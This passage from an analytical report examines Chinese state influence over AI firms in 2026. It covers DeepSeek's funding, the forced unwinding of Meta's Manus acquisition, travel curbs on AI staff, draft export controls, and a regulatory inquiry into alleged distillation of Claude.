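
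The evidence from 2026 suggests that the state is mainly financing DeepSeek. The fund's special terms look like a small precaution, and nothing in the public record shows the state using its stake to influence a decision. The leadership may have seen little reason to ask for more, because it can already restrict the movements of DeepSeek's staff, and regulators can act against the company's data handling or chatbot without owning any shares. The founder still needs those officials' goodwill even with 99% of the votes, so formal control would gain the party-state little and might drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable.

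DeepSeek fits poorly with the claim that party-state control deters investment in AGI. Tencent lost heavily in the platform crackdown, and a CAC-backed fund later bought a stake in one of its subsidiaries, yet Tencent put 20 billion yuan into a lab whose founder says he wants only to build AGI. NetEase and Meituan, which the crackdown also hurt, invested too. Fear of the party-state did not stop any of them. It may even have encouraged them, because investing in a lab that the leadership favours is a safe way for a platform company to show that it supports national priorities. 杨 found that many investors invested partly to support Chinese AI models.

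The case is weaker evidence about labs without official favour. Investors knew that Xi had received Liang and that a state fund was joining the first round, so they had some assurance that the authorities would not treat DeepSeek's growth as "disorderly". A lab without those signals that wanted to spend as much might have found far fewer backers.

### What a listing would disclose

DeepSeek has not published the amounts it raised or the terms. Most of what outsiders know comes from registry entries, the filings of small indirect investors and unnamed sources. The most important missing document is the company's articles of association, which would show whether the national AI fund has a veto, a board seat or only the votes that come with its shares. Outsiders also don't know whether the October investors face the same five-year restriction as the June ones.

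Even Liang's own investment is hard to trace. The headline figure of 51 billion yuan for the June round includes 20 billion from him, but the shares that DeepSeek issued when it registered the round all went to the partnership and the state fund, and the partnership's 30 billion yuan came from the outside investors. Liang's money must have entered the company some other way, perhaps through an earlier capital increase.

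A stock listing would answer some of these questions, since a prospectus must disclose who controls a company and any special voting arrangements. Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list. But in September 2026 DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer from the venture capital arm of Hillhouse, a large investment firm, and CITIC Securities began examining its books. According to 刘, DeepSeek reportedly plans to file its prospectus at the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

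DeepSeek has chosen to list on Shanghai's Star Market, where Ant was due to list in 2020. A mainland listing avoids the automatic cybersecurity review, but the exchange and the CSRC must still approve it. Officials could delay the sale while dozens of investors waited for a chance to recover their money. This would give officials far more influence over DeepSeek than the national AI fund's 0.39% stake, at least until the shares began to trade.

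## The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

DeepSeek's investors hope to get their money back through a stock listing in Shanghai. The owners of Manus, an AI agent developed by Chinese engineers, chose the quicker option of selling the company, and Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Four months later the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the sale, even though Meta is American and Manus was registered in Singapore.

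### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started his first software company in Wuhan around 2015. In April 2022 he and his colleagues set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers built the early version of Manus. The group added a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., around 2023. These details come from Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, a paper by a Chinese disputes lawyer.

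Manus, which appeared in March 2025, carries out whole tasks by itself, such as researching a market or ranking job applicants. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus, and one of Benchmark's partners joined the board. Press reports put the company's value at about $500 million. In the summer Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off employees. The move let it get around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). But two affiliates in Beijing stayed active, and the group never legally separated them from the rest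 of the business, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026).

By December Manus had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, growing 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. On December 29 Manus announced it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

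On January 8, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. On April 27, the NDRC's security review office prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to reverse it. The one-sentence announcement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

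The separation took about four months. From the start of June, Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus (Stan 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On August 11 Manus told users that it would become independent again and would have to delete some of the data they had created since the sale. It scheduled the deletion for August 24, leaving them less than two weeks to download their work (Stanciuc 2026, *China would not let Meta keep Manus*). By the beginning of September Manus was operating independently.

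### How China reached a company in Singapore

The NDRC's office acted under the foreign investment security review rules of 2020. O'Melveny called this the first time that China had used them to undo a completed deal. The legal argument probably went as follows, based on the text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* and the Chambers paper's reconstruction:

1. Article 2 covers investment that a foreigner makes in China "directly or indirectly". Engineers in Beijing had developed Manus, so officials could treat the purchase of its Singapore company as an indirect purchase of a Chinese business.
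2. Article 4 counts key technologies and important internet services among the sensitive fields, and Meta had gained control by buying the whole company.
3. Article 12 lets the office reverse a deal that has already closed.
4. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so Meta could not appeal to a higher agency or sue in a Chinese court.

The first step is the most open to dispute. The rules do not specify how much of a company's history, staff or technology must be Chinese before the sale of its foreign parent counts as investment in China. Both O'Melveny and the Chambers paper noted that the decision referred to the Manus "project" instead of a named company, and took this as a sign that officials were looking beyond the corporate structure. But Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) refers to "the Manus acquisition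 project", where "project" means the deal, not the technology. The wording is therefore weak evidence for the lawyers' reading, although the outcome supports it.

Other laws would have been harder to use. O'Melveny explained that export controls and data rules do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. SAMR could have reviewed the deal as a merger, but it would have had to show evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning.

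TechNode reported that the parties had not followed the required procedures for exporting technology and data. No agency has published such a finding. The Chambers paper noted that the relevant entry in China's export control list covers certain AI technologies only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. It is unclear whether any of Manus's technology fits that description.

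To enforce the order, Chinese officials could use their authority over the Beijing affiliates, and over the founders whenever they were in China. They had no authority over Meta's offices in California or Singapore, but Meta chose not to contest the order. The Chambers paper suggests that a prohibition usually follows failed negotiations, since the rules let parties change a deal or accept conditions. No public record shows whether Meta had the chance to do either.

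### Whether the founders could leave China

The founders probably could not leave China in the spring of 2026, though there may never have been a formal ban. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave for now. According to the Chambers paper, the newspaper described this as guidance. According to Quartz (2026), Reuters later reported that Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had gone to Beijing in March to meet regulators and that the authorities had since barred them from leaving. The Ministry of Commerce said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

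The two reports differ on the form of the restriction but agree on its effect. After Didi ignored a suggestion from the CAC, few Chinese executives would have treated official advice as optional. Keeping the founders in China would also have helped officials enforce the order, because Manus could hardly become an independent company again without them.

The authorities now have a clearer legal basis for such restrictions. Border rules in force since September 15 allow them to stop citizens from leaving the country over technology export violations that endanger industrial or technological security, according to the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

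### The overseas-investment rules of July 2026

The security review rules let officials act against Meta's purchase, but only after Manus had moved abroad. On June 1, five weeks after the Manus order, the State Council issued regulations on outbound investment that cover the move itself. They took effect on July 1. The table shows how they would apply to a start-up that follows the same route as Manus. It draws on the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* and on Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026).

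| Step | What the regulations provide |
|---|---|
| Founders living in China set up a company in Singapore | This can count as outbound investment, because "investors" include individuals resident in China. |
| The company moves its engineers there | Article 13 forbids using staff transfers, remote guidance or training to send restricted technology abroad without permission. |
| The owners agree to sell to a foreign buyer | Article 15 allows a security review of the sale of overseas assets as well as their purchase. |
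| The sale closes and officials object | Article 28 lets agencies order owners to dispose of shares and assets if they defy a review. |

Article 13 matters most for AI companies, because much of their value is in what their engineers know. Mayer Brown noted that some investors had regarded staff transfers as a legal grey area. A founder may now need a licence before relocating a research team, even if nobody takes any code or data.

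A company that makes a prohibited investment and refuses to withdraw it faces a fine of only 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested, or at most $750,000 on a $75 million investment. (The English translation gives 5% to 10%, but the Chinese text has the per-thousand sign, ‰.) The authorities can also confiscate unlawful gains and ban an investor from investing abroad for up to three years. Confiscation is the greater threat to a founder who has just sold a company for hundreds of millions of dollars.

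The state broadcaster CGTN presented the regulations as guardrails for companies expanding abroad (*China Unveils New Outbound Investment Rules To Strengthen Cross-Border Safeguards*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury found that they largely keep the existing system of approvals and filings. The regulations' effect on start-ups will depend on details the government had not settled when it issued the rules, including which deals need a security review, how long a review may take and how they will apply to individuals.

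### Limits on American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC had told several private technology firms, including the AI model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American investment unless the government approved it. It also reported that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance, and did not want it to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. Reuters' summary of the report first said regulators had "told" ByteDance this, but Reuters later corrected the wording to "decided on". No Chinese official confirmed any of it, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

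If the report is accurate, the approval requirement is quite different from the security review, which deals with foreign control. A fund that bought 2% of Moonshot would usually have no control, but Moonshot would still need approval to take its money.

The American government also restricts some American investments in Chinese AI, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed extending the restrictions to high-performance computing and other fields, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). Chinese labs would therefore struggle to raise American money even if the NDRC lifted its limits. This makes it difficult to blame a shortage of foreign capital on the party-state alone.

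Selling shares through a stock market listing is also becoming harder. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) noted that the CSRC was tightening its approach to "red chip" structures, in which an offshore parent lists on behalf of a Chinese business. Foreign investors in particular have relied on these structures to sell their shares.

### National security or a warning to founders

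The government has never published its security reasoning, so the official case comes mostly from state media. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad and stressed the intense international competition in AI. CGTN (2026) mentioned critical technology, data security and the company's complicated restructuring.

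Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, wrote in *The Meta-Manus deal* that officials probably objected to an American competitor gaining Manus's algorithms, its engineers and data connected to China. He thought they also saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese regulation.

The opposing view is that the order punished the founders for leaving. The Chambers paper, which was broadly sympathetic to the government, called the order a warning to "those who come later". Its concern was teams that use China's cheap engineers, data and electricity to build a product, then move abroad to sell it to a large American company. The order concerned only the deal, but the reported travel restrictions also affected the founders personally.

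The timing is evidence against the idea that officials were punishing Manus for relocating. The company moved in mid-2025, and no agency publicly objected for about six months. The Ministry of Commerce announced its assessment ten days after the sale to Meta. Officials also let Manus resume business for users abroad, and there is no public record of a fine against the founders. If leaving had been the main offence, officials would have had good reason to act earlier and demand more.

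A narrow security explanation also has problems. By April, Meta had spent four months integrating Manus, and former Manus employees were working in its Singapore office. Even if officials made Meta return the company, Meta's engineers would keep what they had already learned. The order could therefore do much more to prevent future sales than to recover Manus's technology.

Officials were probably most concerned that Manus had both left China and sold itself to an American rival. They seem to have treated keeping promising AI companies out of American ownership as a security goal in its own right, so security and deterrence were not really separate motives. The July regulations go further by letting officials stop a similar company from leaving before any buyer appears.

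The order is evidence against the claim that the party-state generally relaxes its control under pressure. Technological rivalry led officials to give DeepSeek support and state money, but it also led them to undo the sale of Manus. Officials may let an AI company grow more freely at home while making it harder for the company to move abroad.

### Who owns Manus now

Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao run Manus again, but its ownership was still unsettled in early September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Tencent had discussed becoming the largest shareholder. It is unclear whether that happened, or whether Meta has got its money back.

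Earlier, on June 11, Stan wrote that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. A week later The Information reported that early investors planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) named HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent among them. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would make it easier for the regulators it had moved away from to control it.

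Benchmark was not among the named buyers, although restoring the position before Meta's purchase would strictly mean giving Benchmark its shares back. But if the NDRC is discouraging American investment in AI start-ups, the founders have reason to prefer Chinese owners.

The buyback could be very good for the early investors. Manus's annualised revenue had reportedly risen from about $100 million at the time of the sale to between $400 million and $500 million by June (ChinaTechNews, *Manus original investors seek to buy back AI startup from Meta*, 2026). A price of $2 billion was about 20 times annualised revenue in December but only four to five times in June. Meta would lose the benefit of that growth because it would have to sell at the price it had paid. The investors, however, would have to pay cash for shares that they could no longer easily sell to a foreign buyer.

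### What a blocked sale does to expected returns

Most start-ups fail, so investors depend on a few very profitable sales to make up for the rest. Blocking foreign buyers can therefore reduce what investors will pay for every start-up, including those that no foreigner would have bought.

The figures in this example are hypothetical and do not describe Manus. An investor pays $10 million for 10% of a young AI company. If the company does extremely well, a foreign buyer would pay $2 billion for it, but the best Chinese offer would be $1 billion.

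| Outcome | Chance | Value of the 10% stake if foreign sales are allowed | Value if they are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great success | 10% | $200 million | $100 million |
| Moderate success, with a $500 million sale or listing in China | 20% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Failure | 70% | nothing | nothing |
| Expected value | | $30 million | $20 million |

If foreign sales are allowed, the investor has a 10% chance of $200 million and a 20% chance of $50 million, for an expected value of $30 million. Blocking those sales cuts the expected return from three times the original investment to twice. If investors think officials will block only half of such sales, the expected value is $25 million.

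An investor who still wants to triple their money on average would now pay only about $6.7 million for the same stake. The founder can accept a third less funding or sell 15% of the company instead of 10% to raise the full $10 million. The founder's shares also lose a third of their expected value. This hurts the founder more than the investor, because founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, while an investor can spread the risk over dozens.

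O'Melveny expected the order to discourage cross-border AI deals. The order may keep existing companies in China but lead some founders to start new ones abroad, before they have any Chinese research or staff for officials to claim.

The effect should be much smaller for labs that were never likely to sell to foreigners. If a lab has a 1% chance of a great success with a foreign buyer and a 29% chance of a moderate success in China, blocking foreign sales lowers its expected value by about 6%, from $16.5 million to $15.5 million. DeepSeek is closer to this case, because its investors are counting on a Shanghai listing. The Manus order is therefore more likely to reduce funding for young companies with customers abroad than for the large Chinese labs that say they are trying to build AGI.

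## State controls on AI firms' staff, models and user data

The Manus order undid a sale that had closed four months earlier. In 2026 the party-state also tried to control who and what could leave China, starting with the people who build AI models.

### Travel approval for leading AI staff

Some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, published in May 2026. Its unnamed sources said that agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives of the requirement. Officials chose people for their perceived importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The government has not published a list or any criteria, so it is unclear how many people need approval.

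Travel limits tightened in stages. The authorities told top AI founders and researchers in 2025 to avoid the United States but did not ban travel there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bloomberg. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their travel plans, though they did not always need permission.

Some DeepSeek staff also had to hand in their passports, according to a report in The Information cited in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described the same practice at other labs, citing Bloomberg. But Bloomberg's report mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned firms, so the evidence that private labs other than DeepSeek do this is weak.

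China has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and state-firm executives. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) describes the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies as new. People who take a job at a nuclear institute can expect such limits, but most of DeepSeek's researchers joined the private company before anyone had reported that its staff would face them.

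In late September, Bloomberg reported that the travel limits had spread to some families, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives reportedly now need approval even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources expected officials to add more people to the list. They did not describe a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list. A later Newtalk article noted that officials had not confirmed the extension, and that older limits on people in sensitive posts had sometimes also covered relatives.

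### What the exit rules of September 2026 allow

The government's published regulation on leaving and entering China does not describe this approval system. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and it took effect on September 15. Article 4 matters most for AI firms. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

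| | Published regulation | Practice described by unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Citizens who break export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger security | People whose AI or chip work officials consider strategically important |
| Restriction | A ban on leaving China | Approval before travelling abroad |
| Family members | Article 4 does not mention them | Some spouses and children also need approval |
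| Duration | No fixed limit | Unknown |
| Written reasons | Required, unless giving them could affect national security or a criminal investigation | Unknown |

Article 4 names no industry, although Prior wrote that the rules specifically target people working in batteries, rare earths and AI. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, concluded that a ban requires a violation, not just a particular occupation or employer. They added that the regulation does not create a new system of exit approvals. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export control information, read Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who might threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. The wording supports Song and Guan, since every ground for a ban in Article 4 involves some unlawful conduct.

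The approval system also existed by late May, more than three months before the regulation took effect. It probably works through employers. Song and Guan explained that requiring public officials to get their organisation's permission to travel is an internal matter, legally separate from a ban that border officers enforce. If AI labs run a similar system on official instructions, a researcher who is refused a trip may get no written decision to challenge.

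The regulation could still become a serious threat to AI staff, depending on what the export control rules cover. Song and Guan advised companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. A researcher who discusses training methods at a foreign conference might break the rules if those methods are on the control list.

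The National Immigration Administration told Global Times that the new exit-entry rules would make lawful travel easier (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). That may be true for most citizens, but it does little to reassure researchers who already need permission to travel.

### Talks about restricting access to Chinese models

In June and early July, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a start-up also known as Zhipu, to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the NDRC attended. This account comes from *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times and based on three unnamed sources.

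The talks covered closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also covered unreleased models. One source said officials discussed treating any leak or theft of a firm's AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

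American technology was part of the reason. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos, a model from the American lab Anthropic that can exploit software vulnerabilities, against China. The US government had set a precedent in June by ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models. It later lifted the controls on one of them, but Mythos remained available only to some trusted American organisations.

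A strict rule would have hurt Chinese labs, which have won foreign users largely by offering cheap models that people can download. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said Beijing was trying to balance its models' competitiveness against security risks, among other aims. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a compromise under which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be available only in China.

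### The October draft export controls

The draft that followed was milder than the summer talks had suggested. On October 16 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The restrictions would cover designs for some advanced AI chips.

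Two of the other AI items, technologies for generating malicious code and for finding software vulnerabilities, closely match the Mythos abilities that reportedly worried officials. The commerce ministry, however, called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country.

For most labs, the effect depends on how they supply a model to foreign customers. The table follows the ministry's explanation in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's servers.

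| How the lab supplies its model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| As open-source technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| As an export of open-source technology that is not exempt | May qualify for automatic licensing |
| On the Chinese firm's own cloud overseas | Can use simplified procedures |
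| Installed locally overseas, for example on a customer's servers | Can be restricted if it transfers a listed technology |

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, but firms had to start registering exports of listed technologies on the day it was published. They must do so on the commerce ministry's online system until the final catalogue takes effect. Exports include licensing a technology for use abroad and any transfer of its ownership or actual control to an overseas entity. Firms must also register exports already under way. The lending rules that disrupted Ant's share sale were also a draft, but they gave existing lenders time to adjust.

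On October 22 an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, had completed registration. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the registrations covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. The announcement changed nothing for people abroad who were already using DeepSeek's models, but it suggests that labs need to register at least some new open releases, even though technology that is already public is exempt.

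A wait as short as six days may not be typical, because a state-linked account chose to publicise these two cases, probably to reassure foreign developers. A less favoured lab could wait longer without anyone outside the company knowing.

### The inquiry into users' prompts

In September 2026 the CAC began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had exposed their users' data to Anthropic. Anthropic had alleged in a report on September 10 that seven Chinese labs passed their customers' requests to its model Claude to collect the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

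According to Anthropic, Chinese chatbot companies forwarded users' questions to Claude without telling the users, and spread the requests over many fraudulent accounts to hide the volume. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in ten days, sent through 5,380 such accounts. It also reported that the prompts contained names, email addresses and company information, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site. The Israeli outlet Ynet (2026) reported that some questions concerned military sites.

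The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the inquiry, citing people with knowledge of it. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, relayed that CAC staff had visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. It said officials feared that military, police and business data had reached an American company in breach of China's data security rules.

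The CAC summoned all seven labs that Anthropic had named, but soon concentrated on these two. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, gave Anthropic's figures:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | about 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

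Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, said the CAC had focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. That explanation fits a concern about sensitive data leaving China. The CAC did not choose its targets by volume, since Alibaba accounted for about 80% of the roughly 190 million exchanges with all the labs. None of these accounts suggests that the CAC objected to the labs learning from Claude.

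Anthropic competes with these labs and had an interest in accusing them. The CAC's visits show that it took the accusation seriously, but not that it has confirmed the claim. When Stan wrote on September 22, neither company had commented publicly and the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

DeepSeek could probably afford a fine. Under the 5% cap that applied to Didi, it would owe at most about $50 million at its September rate of revenue, or 0.3% of what it raised in its October funding round. The CAC's other powers are more dangerous to the company. The CAC licenses AI services in China, can order a company to withdraw a product, and could propose a cybersecurity review like Didi's. A long investigation could delay DeepSeek's planned Shanghai listing, even if it ended without a fine.

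### Effects on recruitment, foreign sales and fundraising

The travel limits are likely to make recruitment harder, but nobody has published figures on researchers who left or turned down jobs because of them. Prior quoted Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, who thought that restricting skilled workers would do more damage than restricting capital. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she said. Bloomberg warned that the limits could make it harder for AI firms to attract and keep staff.

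The travel limits can also help a lab keep its researchers, because people who need permission to travel are harder for foreign companies to hire. They don't stop Chinese competitors, which are the companies known to have hired researchers away from DeepSeek. The limits probably hurt a lab most when it tries to recruit Chinese researchers who live abroad. Someone with a good job in California might come home for a few years if they could go back later, but they have much more reason to hesitate if success in China could lead to travel limits on them, their spouse and their children.

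Foreign sales through apps and APIs should continue much as before. The draft would mainly affect customers who want to run a model on their own servers, often because they do not want to send their data to a Chinese company. They could still use openly released models, but a lab might need a licence to sell them a closed one. The simplified procedures for a firm's own overseas cloud would favour companies such as Alibaba, which already runs one, over start-ups without their own data centres abroad.

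Labs may also find it harder to reassure foreign governments. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that a US congressional commission visited China in July but could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. Analysts took this as a sign that Beijing has become more selective in its AI diplomacy, though the firms may have had their own reasons to avoid a body that advises Congress on security threats from China.

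DeepSeek's experience suggests that these controls do little to stop a favoured lab from raising money in China. Reports of limits on its staff's travel appeared before its June funding round closed. The CAC inquiry became public before DeepSeek closed a much larger round in October, in which state-backed institutions also invested. The investors evidently did not expect the inquiry to ruin the company.

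A foreign investor who gained control of a lab's technology would now trigger the registration requirement as well as the older investment reviews. Founders who need approval to travel will also find it harder to meet investors overseas. If officials carry out their idea of restricting who may fund AI start-ups, those with few Chinese backers would suffer most.

### Protected assets or a reason to build elsewhere

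One interpretation is that the party-state now treats AI firms as national assets that it should both protect and help. The October draft's exemptions for APIs and apps support this, because officials who only wanted to keep technology at home would have had little reason to include them. In August the CAC published a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help Chinese digital companies, including AI firms, compete internationally. Trivium China noted on a podcast that the plan also contained pointed language about companies' bad behaviour abroad. A month after publishing the plan, the CAC was questioning DeepSeek's staff, so firms that the state protects still face scrutiny.

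Critics expect the controls to drive people away. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the German broadcaster DW that the measures showed Beijing was deeply concerned about economic weakness and money leaving the country. He warned that they could erode confidence and speed up the outflow. Concern about capital flight fits the exit regulation's wider checks on travellers better than it fits the limits on AI staff. If that were the main worry, officials would have started with the richest people, not with researchers chosen for the importance of their work.

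Gao's warning about confidence applies even if he is wrong about the motive and officials only want to protect technology, because much of the burden still falls on the founder and the founder's family. According to the Reuters sources, the authorities also began investigating in 2026 whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. A founder who plans to start in Beijing and move later therefore has to expect trouble with the authorities over the move, even without a buyer like Meta.

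For large labs, the evidence so far favours the first interpretation. DeepSeek kept its foreign users, completed its export registration quickly and raised more money than ever while under investigation. The critics' case is stronger for people who have not yet started a company or joined a lab. They can still choose where to work, and the restrictions begin only once officials consider someone important. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might respond by leaving earlier in their careers. If they do, the loss will be hard to measure, because Chinese investment figures don't count companies that were never founded there.

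## Whether fear of the state holds back large investments in AGI

In 2026 China's largest platforms spent far more on data centres and chips than in earlier years, while officials tightened their control over AI staff and foreign investment. Fear of the party-state therefore probably does not rule out very large investments, though the firms might have spent even more without it.

### The case for each claim

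The analysts who come closest to arguing that fear of the state holds back large investments in AGI each make only part of the case. A commentary in Fortune (2021) warned that state intervention could undercut the entrepreneurial energy behind China's technology industry. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, explained how this could happen. After the crackdown, founders and investors no longer knew which strategies regulators would accept once a firm grew large, so they became less willing to fund new firms.

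ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate by an anonymous author in early 2025, raised a similar worry about DeepSeek. The sceptical speaker recalled that Premier Li Keqiang had courted Jack Ma in 2013, years before the authorities cracked down on Alibaba. On this view, an invitation from Xi gives a founder little lasting protection.

These worries are more serious for AGI because a lab has to commit its money long before anyone knows how later leaders will treat the lab. Investors would bear the full loss if the lab failed but might keep only part of the gain if it succeeded.

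Singer and Sheehan (2025) argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders loosen their control when they think the country is behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. Economic growth has usually pushed policy in the same direction. In 2021 Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy grew 8.4%, so leaders thought the country was strong enough to withstand the crackdown. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they saw that China had fallen behind, just as growth slumped.

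The rules on generative AI are their best example. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and all their models' output, which is effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, was softer and included many of the scholars' suggestions. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

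Singer and Sheehan's account gives less guidance about the years since. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored leaders' confidence, which favors tighter control, but the economy stayed weak, which favors leniency. Singer and Sheehan did not predict which pressure would prove stronger. They did report that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders and had told headhunters not to approach its staff, which were early signs of tightening. Officials have since let labs raise huge sums in China and made it harder for their people and technology to leave the country. A supporter of the bending claim could explain either policy after the fact, citing weak growth for the leniency and technological confidence for the restrictions.

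### What the claims predict

| | If fear deters investment | If officials bend under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Firms that suffered in the crackdown spend less on AI than they could afford | Spending rises after officials ease their controls |
| Firm size | Founders keep their labs small or sell them early | Officials tolerate very large labs while they need them |
| Founders' conduct | Founders avoid talking about AGI | Founders speak freely while the economy is weak |
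| Location | Founders move research abroad before it becomes valuable | Labs stay because conditions in China improve |

Founders' public statements do not fit the claim that fear of the state deters investment in AGI, because people who thought their AGI ambitions would alarm officials would be unlikely to advertise them. ChinaTalk quoted Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the retreat that became the Communist Party's founding legend. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal.

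The founders may feel safe saying this because officials use the same term. In 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of AGI. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest aim. ChinaTalk's sceptic thought officials meant the modest version, and noted that one ministry's projects under this heading called for data centres with just 1,024 chips. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, argued that AGI had become part of national planning, and that the State Council's AI plan of August 2025 contained targets linked to it. That plan came out after the ChinaTalk debate, so the sceptic's reading may be out of date. Under either reading, a founder can pursue the ambitious version while using language the leadership has approved.

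The evidence from where firms locate is mixed. Manus left China and sold itself to Meta, as one would expect if fear of the state drove firms away, although American investment limits were also a reason for the move. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax kept their main operations in China. Since 2026, their staying has been weaker evidence that they are content there, because new exit and investment rules make leaving much harder.

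### What Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend

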